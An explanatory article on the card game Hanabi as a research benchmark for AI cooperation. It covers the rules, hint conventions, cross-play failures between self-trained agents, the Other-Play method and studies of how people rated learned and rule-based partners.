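# Hanabi as a test of whether AI agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners

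## What is Hanabi, and why does it test cooperation?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The French designer Antoine Bauza created the game, which came out in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, an industry award for the best board game of the year, in 2013. The name is Japanese for fireworks. Players work together to lay out cards in the right order. Each player can see every hand except their own, so they depend on the others to learn what they hold, and the rules restrict what the others may tell them.

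In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI, a common test on which research groups can compare their agents (programs that play the game). They argued that a good Hanabi player has to work out why a partner made a move, and that AI systems will need the same skill to work with people.

### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other player can see. The team shares eight information tokens and three lives, and tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible.

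A player must do one of three things on each turn:

- Give a hint. This costs a token. The player names one colour or one rank and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches. If the partner has two green cards, a green hint has to cover both.
- Discard a card. This wins back one token, so it is illegal while the team still has all eight.
- Play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the stack, and a 5 that completes a stack also brings back a token. If it is not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life.

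After playing or discarding a card, a player draws a replacement without looking at it. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after someone draws the last card.

The rulebook and the research code differ slightly on which hints are allowed. The 2019 rulebook from the French publisher Cocktail Games lets a player say "you have no white cards", while Bard and colleagues allow only hints that match at least one card.

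Discarding is risky because there are few copies of each card. Once both green 2s are in the discard pile, no higher green card can score, and the team has permanently lost four points. Each color has only one 5, so discarding it once loses that point.

### Why literal hints run out

A hint's grounded information is what it literally reveals under the rules. For example, a hint might tell a player that two of their cards are red, and therefore that the other three are not. If a team could identify every useful card this way, Hanabi would mostly be a matter of keeping track of hints.

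Bard and colleagues calculated that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game. The players start with eight hint tokens and get one back for completing each of the first four stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). The other tokens come from discards. Of the 50 cards, 25 belong on the stacks, which leaves 25 to discard. But when the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards and can play at most one each in the final round. The other eight never return a token, so at most 17 discards do, and 8 + 4 + 17 = 29. With more players, the team holds more cards at the end, so the maximum is lower.

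Fully identifying a card requires knowing both its colour and its rank, so 25 cards would take 50 hints if each hint applied to only one card. Hints often apply to several cards, which reduces the number needed, but the hint that covers the most cards is often not the one the team needs. Telling a player about four blue cards reveals more than pointing out a single 1, but early in the game the 1 is the card the team can play. Real games also use far fewer hints than the maximum. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a paper on cooperation between people and AI, draws on 2,040 recorded two-player games with 43,222 hints, or about 21 per game.

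### Asking why the partner gave the hint

Players make up for their limited information by inferring meaning from each other's choices. Bard and colleagues illustrate this with a four-player game in which Players 0 to 3 move in that order. On Player 0's turn, Player 1 holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that can't be played because the yellow stack already has a 1.

Player 0 could point out the 1s, but Player 1 would then not know which of them to play. So Player 0 points to the red 1 and says only that it is red, which doesn't tell Player 1 its rank. But hint tokens are scarce, and Player 1 can see that Player 2 has a blue 1 that was also worth a hint. Player 0 had little reason to use a token on the red card unless it was playable, so Player 1 plays it. Player 1 may also infer that one of their other cards might be a 1 that nobody needs, since Player 0 chose to give the colour and not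 the rank. According to Bard and colleagues, even complete beginners signal playable cards in this way and confidently play cards they have only partly identified.

A convention is a shared understanding that gives a hint or move a meaning beyond what the rules state. A simple one is "If my partner points at a card, I should play it." It works only if both players share it. Players also use hints to protect a card, such as the last remaining copy of a red 4. If Player 0 meant "keep this" and Player 1 understood "play this", the team loses a life and perhaps the card.

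The finesse extends this reasoning to get two cards played for one hint token. In the same position, Player 0 tells Player 2 about a 2. The card is the red 2, which cannot be played yet because the red stack is empty. A white 2 would be playable, so Player 2 will probably assume the card is white and play it by mistake. But Player 1 moves first and can see that it is the red 2. To Player 1, the hint looks like a blunder unless Player 1 holds the red 1 in some predictable place, such as the most recently drawn card. Player 1 therefore plays that card without seeing it. It is the red 1, so Player 2 can then play the red 2 successfully.

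The H-Group, a community of online players, publishes its conventions for interpreting hints. In its *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint to play a card is a promise that the card will become playable, and teammates who hold the missing cards must play them first. They look first among the cards they already have hints about. If none fits, they play their unhinted cards from left to right until the hinted card is playable.

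This form of the move needs a player sitting between the giver and the receiver, so *Hanabi: A beginner's guide to conventions and strategies*, a forum post by players, lists it for three or more players. Two players have their own conventions, some of which need no hint. FireFlower is a rule-based agent, meaning that a person wrote its policy (its full rule for choosing an action from what it has seen so far) by hand. One of its conventions is to discard a card that both sides know to be playable. Because this would otherwise be a waste, the partner can infer that they hold another copy, in a position the convention specifies, and play it without a hint.

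### Many conventions work, but not with each other

The rules don't favour one set of conventions over another. Under the simple convention above, a red hint on one card means "play the red card". Some experienced players use a system in which a colour hint means "play the unhinted card to the left of the hinted one". Both are sensible ways to use a hint token, but if a player who follows one convention gives a correct hint to a player who follows the other, the second player will play the wrong card.

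Conventions can also give a hint a meaning far removed from its literal content. HatBot, a rule-based agent for five players, uses a trick from logic puzzles about coloured hats. It uses a fixed formula to choose a recommended action for each of its four teammates, converts the recommendations to numbers, adds them up and takes the remainder after division. The remainder determines who gets the hint and whether it names a colour or a rank. Each teammate can see the other three teammates' hands, so they can recalculate those three recommendations and subtract them to find their own. One hint therefore instructs four players, but only those who know the code can understand it. HatBot and the much more human-looking FireFlower both average over 20 points in teams of their own kind.

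According to Board Game Arena, a website where people play Hanabi online, teams must agree on a convention, and games go badly when teammates interpret clues very differently. Even the H-Group's rules leave room for variety. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe them as a collection of techniques that players learn, combine and adapt to their skill level.

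Chess and two-player poker don't have this difficulty because they are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, strategies from different equilibria are interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, $(A, B)$ and $(A', B')$, and is worth $v$ to the first player. Strategy $A$ secures the first player at least $v$ against any opponent, and $B'$ holds the first player to at most $v$, so playing $A$ against $B'$ yields exactly $v$. An agent that finds any equilibrium by playing against itself is therefore guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff against a stranger.

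Cooperative games lack that guarantee. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid a collision. They succeed if they all swerve left or all swerve right, but robots from separate training runs will crash half the time. Cooperative games can also have bad equilibria. If all players send random hints and ignore the ones they receive, no player gains by being the first to communicate or listen.

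*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a very simple game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Bob then guesses which animal it is, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. (Either player can also stop early for a point or less.) If both players understand "light on" to mean "cat", they earn 10 points every time, and the opposite code works equally well. If they use different codes, they lose 10 every time. Two strangers who each pick a code by coin flip will average zero, so without an agreement they do better to remove the wall and take a certain 5. Hanabi players face the same choice at almost every turn, but with far more possible codes and no wall to remove.

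### Four ways to test an agent

In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with partners it did not train with. If $J(a, b)$ is the average score with policy $a$ in the first seat and $b$ in the second, agent $A$'s self-play score is $J(A_1, A_2)$, and the cross-play score of agents $A$ and $B$ averages the two possible seatings:

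$$XP(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\right]$$

A large gap between the two scores is a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

Cross-play is a way of measuring, while ad hoc team play and zero-shot coordination describe the unfamiliar partner. In ad hoc team play, the partner is unknown and could be anything, including an agent trained by another method, a program with handwritten rules, or a human. Zero-shot coordination is narrower. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine designers who build their agents separately but may agree beforehand on the training method. The agents must then cooperate the first time they meet, with no time to adapt. Treutlein and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the designers may share high-level ideas for a method but no code, parameters or random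 seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance events in a training run).

The distinction between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc team play can change the best move. Hu and colleagues describe two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. A partner trained by ordinary self-play will have settled on one of the nine, but there is no way to know which. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best ad hoc reply to such a partner is to pick among the nine at random, which earns 0.11 on average. If both designers have prepared their agents for strangers, both agents can choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and earn 0.9. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner is also trying to be easy to coordinate with, while ad hoc team play does not. Playing with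 people is ad hoc team play, because they haven't agreed to any training method.

Researchers rarely have several teams build the same method independently. They usually train agents from one implementation with different random seeds and pair them up. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this shortcut for one training method in Yokai, a game that other researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85, so the shortcut made little difference in that case. The study did not include Hanabi.

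### The two challenges of 2019

Bard and colleagues set two tasks. They expected the first, self-play, to be easier. It involves finding policies for all the players that together score as high as possible. One version of this task limits training to 100 million turns, to reward methods that learn from little experience, while the other has no limit on data or computing power.

The second task is ad hoc team play. The agent joins partners it has never encountered, drawn from a pool that should contain varied strategies, learned or written by hand. It first sees ten sample games that its new partners played among themselves. It then takes one seat for a single game, after which the testers erase its memory. They repeat this at least 1,000 times for each team of partners, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games for three or more, copies of one partner fill all the other seats,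 so that poor coordination between two different partners cannot lower the tested agent's score. Bard and colleagues also ask for the partners' own self-play scores as a baseline, and for a table of how the partners score with one another, which shows how varied the pool is.

The ten sample games distinguish this test from zero-shot coordination. An attentive agent could notice, for example, that its partners always play the card to the left of a red hint, and do the same. Bard and colleagues acknowledged that harder versions were possible, such as removing the preview and counting the first ten games. They preferred the preview because it emphasises recognising intent. Their own agents did not use the sample games, so their ad hoc results (close to zero for many pairs) measure only whether fixed conventions happen to match. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues observed in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*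 (2023) that the 2019 paper had left details of the challenge open, and that research had since moved towards partners trained with the same algorithm.

### Two ways to score a lost game

A team bombs out when it loses all three lives, which ends the game. Under the published rules, a team that bombs out with 18 cards on the stacks scores nothing. The Cocktail Games rulebook declares the game lost, and the English rules, reproduced in *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016), award zero points. Bard and colleagues follow these rules, as do Dizdarević and colleagues. Much of the research before 2019 instead let the team keep its 18 points, as did Hu and colleagues, who thought this fairer to partners meeting for the first time. *The Convention Gap* calls the zero score "strict" and the other "partial".

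The two scoring methods agree in every game that does not bomb out, so the choice hardly matters for a strong agent playing with copies of itself. It matters much more with unfamiliar partners, because teams lose lives when they misread hints. When Hu and colleagues paired people with an agent trained by self-play, the teams averaged 9.15 points under partial scoring and bombed out in 85% of games. Strict scoring would have given them at most 3.75, even if every surviving game had been perfect. To convert a partial average to a strict one, multiply the share of games that bombed out by the average points in those games, and subtract the result. Without both figures, readers can't tell whether a 9 in one paper and a 3 in another come from equally good teams.

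## Why do agents that play well with their own copies fail with others?

Self-play rewards a pair of agents for any convention that works between them, even one that no outsider could guess. To test how such agents play with new partners, Bard and colleagues first recorded how well several agents played with copies of themselves, then had agents from separate training runs play together.

### Scores with copies

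Three of the agents learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score:

- ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent) is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible move and has a memory of earlier turns. It practised for 20 billion turns, which Bard and colleagues put at roughly 100 years of work for a single processor.
- Rainbow estimates how many points each move is worth and picks the best one. It sees the current position and the last move, but remembers nothing earlier. It practised for 100 million turns, about a week on one graphics processor.
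- BAD (Bayesian Action Decoder) keeps explicit probabilities for the hidden cards, based on what all the players know. After each move it updates them by calculating which hands would have led the partner's policy to that move.

SmartBot is a rule-based agent that tracks what is publicly known about every hand and uses this to predict what the other players will do. It can also play or discard a card that its partner doesn't realise it knows about, which saves the partner a hint. But the tracking assumes that all the other players follow SmartBot's rules too.

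The table shows average self-play scores out of 25. WTFWThat is a rule-based agent that uses a code similar to HatBot's but works for any number of players.

| Agent | Type | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | learned | 23.92 | not tested |
| SmartBot | rule-based | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| ACHA | learned | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| FireFlower | rule-based | 22.56 | not tested |
| Rainbow | learned | 20.64 | 15.26 |
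| WTFWThat | rule-based | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| HatBot | rule-based | not tested | 22.56 |

The learned agents were competitive in two-player games. But in five-player games, the better of the two that Bard and colleagues tested scored more than three points below SmartBot and eight below WTFWThat, which had a perfect score in 91.5% of its games.

### Scores with strangers

For the ad hoc test, Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player ACHA agents in separate runs with identical settings. About a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. The researchers took ten of the best agents, added their best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games.

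All eleven agents averaged between 20.5 and 22.9 points when playing with copies of themselves. The best of the 55 mixed pairs averaged only 3.43, and the mean over all 55 was about 1. Two of the ACHA agents averaged no more than 0.2 with any other agent. These averages count a game as zero if the players lose all their lives.

In the four-player version, one agent joined three copies of another. Teams of identical agents averaged about 18 to 21 points, while mixed teams averaged about 1.6, with the best averaging 7.28. A single outsider was enough to ruin most games, even though the other three players shared all their conventions.

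Bard and colleagues also tried to pair ACHA with SmartBot. SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules assume nobody would make. Simple fixes to the code produced scores of zero. The researchers then left the rule-based agents out of the test and assumed "without further evidence" that other such pairings would go equally badly. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) later provided some evidence for this by showing that Rainbow agents trained by self-play failed to cooperate well with any of the rule-based agents it tested.

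### What the misreadings look like

Bard and colleagues published tables of how often an agent makes each possible move after each of its partner's moves. The figures below, from two ACHA agents each playing with a copy of itself, show the most common response to a hint. Cards are numbered from 1 (the oldest in the hand) to 5 (the newest).

| Hint received | First ACHA agent | Second ACHA agent |
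|---|---|---|
| Red | discard card 4 (38%) | play card 5 (97%) |
| Yellow | discard card 4 (45%) | play card 2 (94%) |
| Green | discard card 4 (37%) | play card 4 (99%) |
| White | discard card 4 (44%) | play card 4 (98%) |
| Blue | discard card 4 (44%) | play card 2 (95%) |
| Rank 1 | play card 5 (64%) | play card 3 (73%) |
| Rank 5 | play card 4 (55%) | play card 5 (97%) |

The second agent almost always plays a card straight after a colour hint, and the colour determines which card it plays. The first agent responds to all five colours in much the same way. It usually discards card 4, though about 30% of the time it plays card 1 or card 2 instead.

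Suppose these two agents form a team. The first gives a green hint to get card 4 discarded, and the second plays card 4. A card that is fit to throw away is rarely the next one its stack needs, so the team probably loses a life, and it doesn't get the token back that a discard would have earned. In the other direction, the second agent gives a green hint to get card 4 played, and the first agent often discards it. That costs no life, but the team has thrown away a playable card. (The percentages describe games between copies, so they are only a guide to how the two would behave together.)

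Hu and colleagues found a similar clash between two agents trained by self-play with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Agents try random moves while they learn, which makes it harder for a partner to infer anything from a move. SAD therefore also shows the partner, during training only, which move the agent would have made without the randomness. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard card 1", but the other responded to that hint by playing card 2.

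Each time this happens, the team spends a hint token and then plays a card that nobody meant to recommend. At the start of the game, only the fifteen 1s in the 50-card deck are playable, so a team that plays a card without information loses a life about 70% of the time. At that rate, three lives last for about four misread hints. The misplayed card also goes to the discard pile, which may make some points permanently unreachable.

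Agents can also misread the absence of a hint. Bard and colleagues point out that if a convention calls for a signal in certain situations, a partner's silence implies that none of those situations applies. An agent whose training partner always warned it about the last copy of a card will therefore freely discard cards it hasn't been warned about, and may lose a last copy when a new partner doesn't give such warnings. The problem is easy to see in SmartBot, which represents its beliefs explicitly. With an unfamiliar partner, it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible value, because every colour and rank contradicts something the partner did.

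If mismatched conventions cause the failures, partners that behave more alike should score better together. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this with 30 agents, ten from each of three self-play methods. Every agent played 10,000 games with each of the 30, including itself. They also estimated how often each test partner chose the move that the agent's training partner would have chosen in the same position. Scores rose almost linearly with this measure of similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Some of the correlation may arise because poor play lowers similarity. A game that goes wrong leads to positions that neither agent met in training, where their choices are more likely to differ.

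### Why separate runs settle on different conventions

The meaning of a hint depends on every situation in which a player would give it. This makes conventions hard to change one move at a time, which is how reinforcement learning usually explores. Suppose two agents have settled on "green means play card 4". If one of them tries using green for something else, the other still plays card 4 and the team loses points. Training then discourages the new meaning, even if it would have been better once both agents had adopted it. Agents therefore tend to keep whichever conventions happen to work early in training. Bard and colleagues give the difficulty of changing conventions as one reason agents get stuck, and their 50 ACHA runs got stuck on many different ones.

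Rainbow was an exception, because its separate runs converged on nearly the same strategy. Its agents mostly hint ranks, usually to show that the newest card is playable. In the published tables for three Rainbow agents, playing card 5 is the most common response to every rank hint from 1 to 4. Because the agents were so similar, Bard and colleagues entered only one in the ad hoc test. They suggest two possible reasons for the similarity. An agent that remembers only the last move has far fewer strategies available to it. And because early random play almost always ends in a lost game, every run may begin learning from much the same value estimates, close to zero. Rainbow still did poorly with other kinds of agents, averaging between 0 and about 2 points with the ACHA agents.

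How far scores fall also depends on which agents are paired. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play agent from earlier work that averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. The ACHA agents also came from runs with identical settings, but they averaged about 1 with one another. The first agent's score of 20.99 was still a poor predictor of how it would do with other partners, as it averaged only 9.15 with people.

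ACHA and Rainbow did not use sample games, so their ad hoc scores don't measure how well an agent would do if it tried to adapt to its partner.

### Other-Play: training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the training so that it no longer rewards arbitrary choices. In the lever game from the previous section, nine identical levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and averages only $1/9 \approx 0.11$ points with a partner from another run.

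Other-Play trains the agent with a partner that follows the same policy after a random relabelling of everything that is interchangeable. In the lever game, this shuffles the nine identical levers and leaves the tenth alone. If an agent picks the tenth lever with probability $p$, its expected score with such a partner is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

The first term covers both players choosing the tenth lever, and the second covers both choosing among the other nine and matching by luck. The total is 0.11 at $p=0$ and peaks at 0.9 at $p=1$, so the agent learns to pick the tenth lever every time. In an experiment with 30 random seeds, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers. Self-play agents scored the full 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with strangers.

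The general version replaces the self-play objective with an average. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the expected score when the two players use policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average score over all relabellings:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, $N$ is how many there are, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after relabelling.

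This average is also the expected score of two strangers who use the same method but break ties independently. Suppose each designer ends up with a randomly relabelled version of the same policy, $\phi_1(\pi^1)$ and $\phi_2(\pi^2)$. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, so we can undo $\phi_1$ for both. That leaves $\pi^1$ playing with a randomly relabelled $\pi^2$, which is the situation Other-Play trains for. Hu and colleagues conclude that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can raise the score by switching methods alone, and that no other pair of methods with this property scores higher. This guarantee doesn't extend to partners trained in some other way.

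In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the five colours, which can be rearranged in $5! = 120$ ways without affecting the rules. (Ranks aren't interchangeable, because players must lay them in order and the deck has more 1s than 5s.) At the start of every training game, each agent gets its own random recolouring. It sees the cards, stacks and hints in its own colours, and the game translates its moves back. The recolouring preserves a hint's grounded information, because the hint still picks out the same cards and connects them to the right stack.

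Recolouring the cards separately for each player during training eliminates codes based on particular colours. In the second ACHA agent's code, red means "play card 5", yellow or blue means "play card 2", and green or white means "play card 4". If one player hints green to get card 4 played, a partner with its own recolouring is equally likely to see any of the five colours, so it plays card 4 40% of the time, card 2 40% of the time and card 5 20% of the time. The code worked almost every time in self-play but now succeeds only 40% of the time, so training no longer favours it.

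### How much it helped

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. They paired agents trained with the same method and had each pair play 10,000 games. The methods built on SAD, and some agents also learned an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or still unknown.

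| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, even though the cross-play scores differ by nearly 20 points. Other-Play closed much of that gap while barely lowering self-play scores. The prediction task alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, although it does not use colour symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on grounded information and confident predictions, which any partner can share.

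The effect of Other-Play depended on the network. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with agents from separate training runs, while those with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired. The effect also seems to depend on the experiment. When Yu and colleagues trained SAD agents that differed only in their random seed, adding Other-Play lowered the average cross-play score from 14.12 to 11.35.

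### Conventions that survive the relabelling

One of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained with SAD and Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play card 5". The convention is as arbitrary as any colour code, but recolouring can't disrupt it, because a partner who receives a red hint as a blue one will still play card 5. In the notation above, $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every relabelling, so the Other-Play objective gives the convention its full self-play score.

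Other-Play would equally reward "any colour hint means discard card 4", which is close to what the first ACHA agent did. Two Other-Play runs can therefore settle on different conventions and misread each other, just as self-play agents do. Conventions based on rank can also survive, because the relabelling doesn't change ranks. Hu and colleagues saw a mismatch between conventions in their own agents. Their best agent from this group mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a later rank hint meant. The agent that played card 5 after every colour hint was its worst partner.

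Hu and colleagues also tried three methods that don't use symmetry. Two trained a series of agents, starting from one that moved at random, with each new agent learning to play well with its predecessors. These agents never averaged more than 7 points in cross-play, and were weak even in self-play. The third method trained four agents as a group, so that each had to play with several partners. Agents from two such groups averaged about 20 points with each other. The groups had developed different colour codes, but their agents still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints. The researchers found these agents hard for a person to play with.

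## What happened when people played with learned and rule-based agents?

Researchers often use cross-play between agents as a cheap substitute for testing with people. Studies that recruited people found that high cross-play scores were a poor predictor of which agents players liked.

### A pilot with 20 club players

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The researchers told them nothing about either agent and alternated which came first.

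Under partial scoring, teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They bombed out in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

Some shuffles are much harder than others, so Hu and colleagues gave each deck to two people, one playing with each agent. The Other-Play team scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the agents were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in Other-Play's favour would occur about 0.4% of the time.

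Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) later wrote in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that the pilot had used only two decks and so had covered a narrow part of the game. This appears to be a mistake. Twenty people played two games each, for a total of 40 games, and each deck was used for two games, so there were 20 decks. Hu and colleagues also report 20 deck-by-deck comparisons.

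Both agents in the pilot were learned, so it did not compare Other-Play with a rule-based partner. Scores from separate experiments suggested that the two might score similarly with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives 15 as the best average score for a rule-based agent playing with people, and 17 as the average for pairs of people on Hanab.live. But these figures come from different players under different conditions.

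### Other-Play against SmartBot

Siu and colleagues ran what they believed was the first direct comparison of learned and rule-based agents as partners for people in Hanabi. They chose the Other-Play agent because it had the best published cross-play score, and SmartBot because it had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it because, unlike SmartBot, it was designed for unfamiliar partners.

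The 29 participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order across participants and did not reveal which agent was which. After each game, players rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent," on a seven-point scale. At the end they compared the two agents directly.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709). If the choice of agent had no effect on the score, a difference at least this large would still appear about 71% of the time. The paper's main text does not give an average score for either agent. Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting their play.

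The final survey was much less even. On average, participants favoured SmartBot on all seven of these questions, and each result remained significant after a correction for asking several questions:

- which agent they preferred playing with
- which they trusted more
- which they understood more
- which understood them better
- which was the better Hanabi player
- which was more reliable
- which had the better understanding of the game

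On the eighth question, players were split over which agent caused more mental workload. Their comments suggest that a low workload with Other-Play was not always a good sign, because some players had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, said in a news article about the study that all 29 participants reported a clear preference for SmartBot. The paper reports a strong preference across the group but does not describe it as unanimous.

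### High scores with a partner they disliked

Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play, one of them twice. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The participant with the highest combined score also preferred SmartBot, answering 6 on the seven-point scale.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play (three games) | Total with SmartBot (three games) | Preference for SmartBot |
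|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 out of 7 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | strongest possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | strongest possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | strongest possible |

Participant 20 averaged over 23 points a game with Other-Play and under 12 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. These four participants are not typical, since the paper singles them out for their high scores. However, they show that a player can score far higher with one agent and still dislike it.

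Across all games, players' ratings of how well the team was playing correlated weakly with the score (about 0.28), but their ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

### Experts were harsher than novices

Siu and colleagues split participants by how strongly they agreed that they were experienced in Hanabi. They classed the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices, then compared the groups on five of the post-game statements, about how well the team was playing, teamwork, comfort, and whether the player and the agent understood each other's intentions.

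Novices and experts rated SmartBot similarly, but experts rated Other-Play worse than novices did on all five statements. The gap was large on four of them, at more than one standard deviation. Novices rated the two agents about equally.

The statistics probably overstate the certainty of this result. The reported tests have 85 degrees of freedom, as they would if the researchers had treated all 87 surveys about an agent as independent. But 29 people each completed three of those surveys, and one person's answers tend to be similar. With only ten novices, a few unusual people could also have shifted the comparison.

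### Why players may have disliked Other-Play

Many complaints were about moves that made no sense to the player. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another found SmartBot dumb but workable, while Other-Play seemed to know the rules but not how to act as part of a team. The researchers concluded that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust most, especially when they had no obvious benefit.

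Siu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the mismatch. One is that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who are also trying to be easy to coordinate with when they first play together, but people usually learn Hanabi by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing the game afterwards.

Another is that Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. The paper gives the example of Other-Play agents that use colour hints to tell a partner to discard the fifth card. But the agent that Hu and colleagues described used colour hints to mean "play card 5", and it had trained without the prediction task, unlike the agent in this experiment. The example therefore doesn't show that participants encountered such a convention.

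The third concerns experts. The psychologist Gary Klein argued that experienced people make decisions under uncertainty by recognising familiar situations rather than working everything out afresh. Their experience is less useful with a partner whose moves fit no familiar pattern. Siu and colleagues see support for this in the scores, because self-rated experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games but not in Other-Play games. However, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19 respectively, and such a small difference is weak evidence.

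The experiment could not test any of these explanations because it did not vary how understandable an agent was while keeping everything else the same. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, predicted that people would trust an agent more if it could explain its moves afterwards. If so, its ratings would improve without any change in how it plays.

### What the comparison leaves open

Unlike an agent trained by ordinary self-play, the learned agent was trained to avoid private conventions. People disliked it as a partner even though its training method had largely solved the problem between agents, so the result is more discouraging than a failure of ordinary self-play would have been.

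The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the two agents earned equal scores. Siu and colleagues are careful at first, writing that the data do not support Other-Play doing worse, but their conclusion describes the scores as "similar". Individual results varied widely. One participant scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot, while the next four largest gaps, of at least 28 points each, all favoured Other-Play. With so much variation and only 29 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. To show that the scores were practically equal, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter and then rule out anything larger.

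The experiment also included only one agent of each kind. SmartBot and Other-Play differ in their conventions as well as in whether their policies were learned or rule-based, so people may have been reacting to these particular agents rather than to learned and rule-based agents in general. About two thirds of the participants considered themselves experts, and beginners might have shown a weaker preference.

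### More agents and more people

Much of the same team later ran a larger study with eight agents, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They asked whether they could predict an agent's popularity with people from its games with other agents. If so, developers could train agents to be better partners without needing people to play millions of practice games.

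The three rule-based agents were SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The five learned agents were an Other-Play agent, one from a related method called Any-Play, and three from Off-Belief Learning, which starts from what hints literally reveal and adds conventions in a controlled way. The study left out agents trained on human games because their developers had not released them.

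The analysis covered 241 people. Each played four games with one randomly assigned agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point in their average score. After each set of games, they rated their partner, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

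People rated RandomBot lowest, as expected, and the Off-Belief Learning agents among the highest. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. This rules out the simplest interpretation of the 2021 result, that people don't like learned partners.

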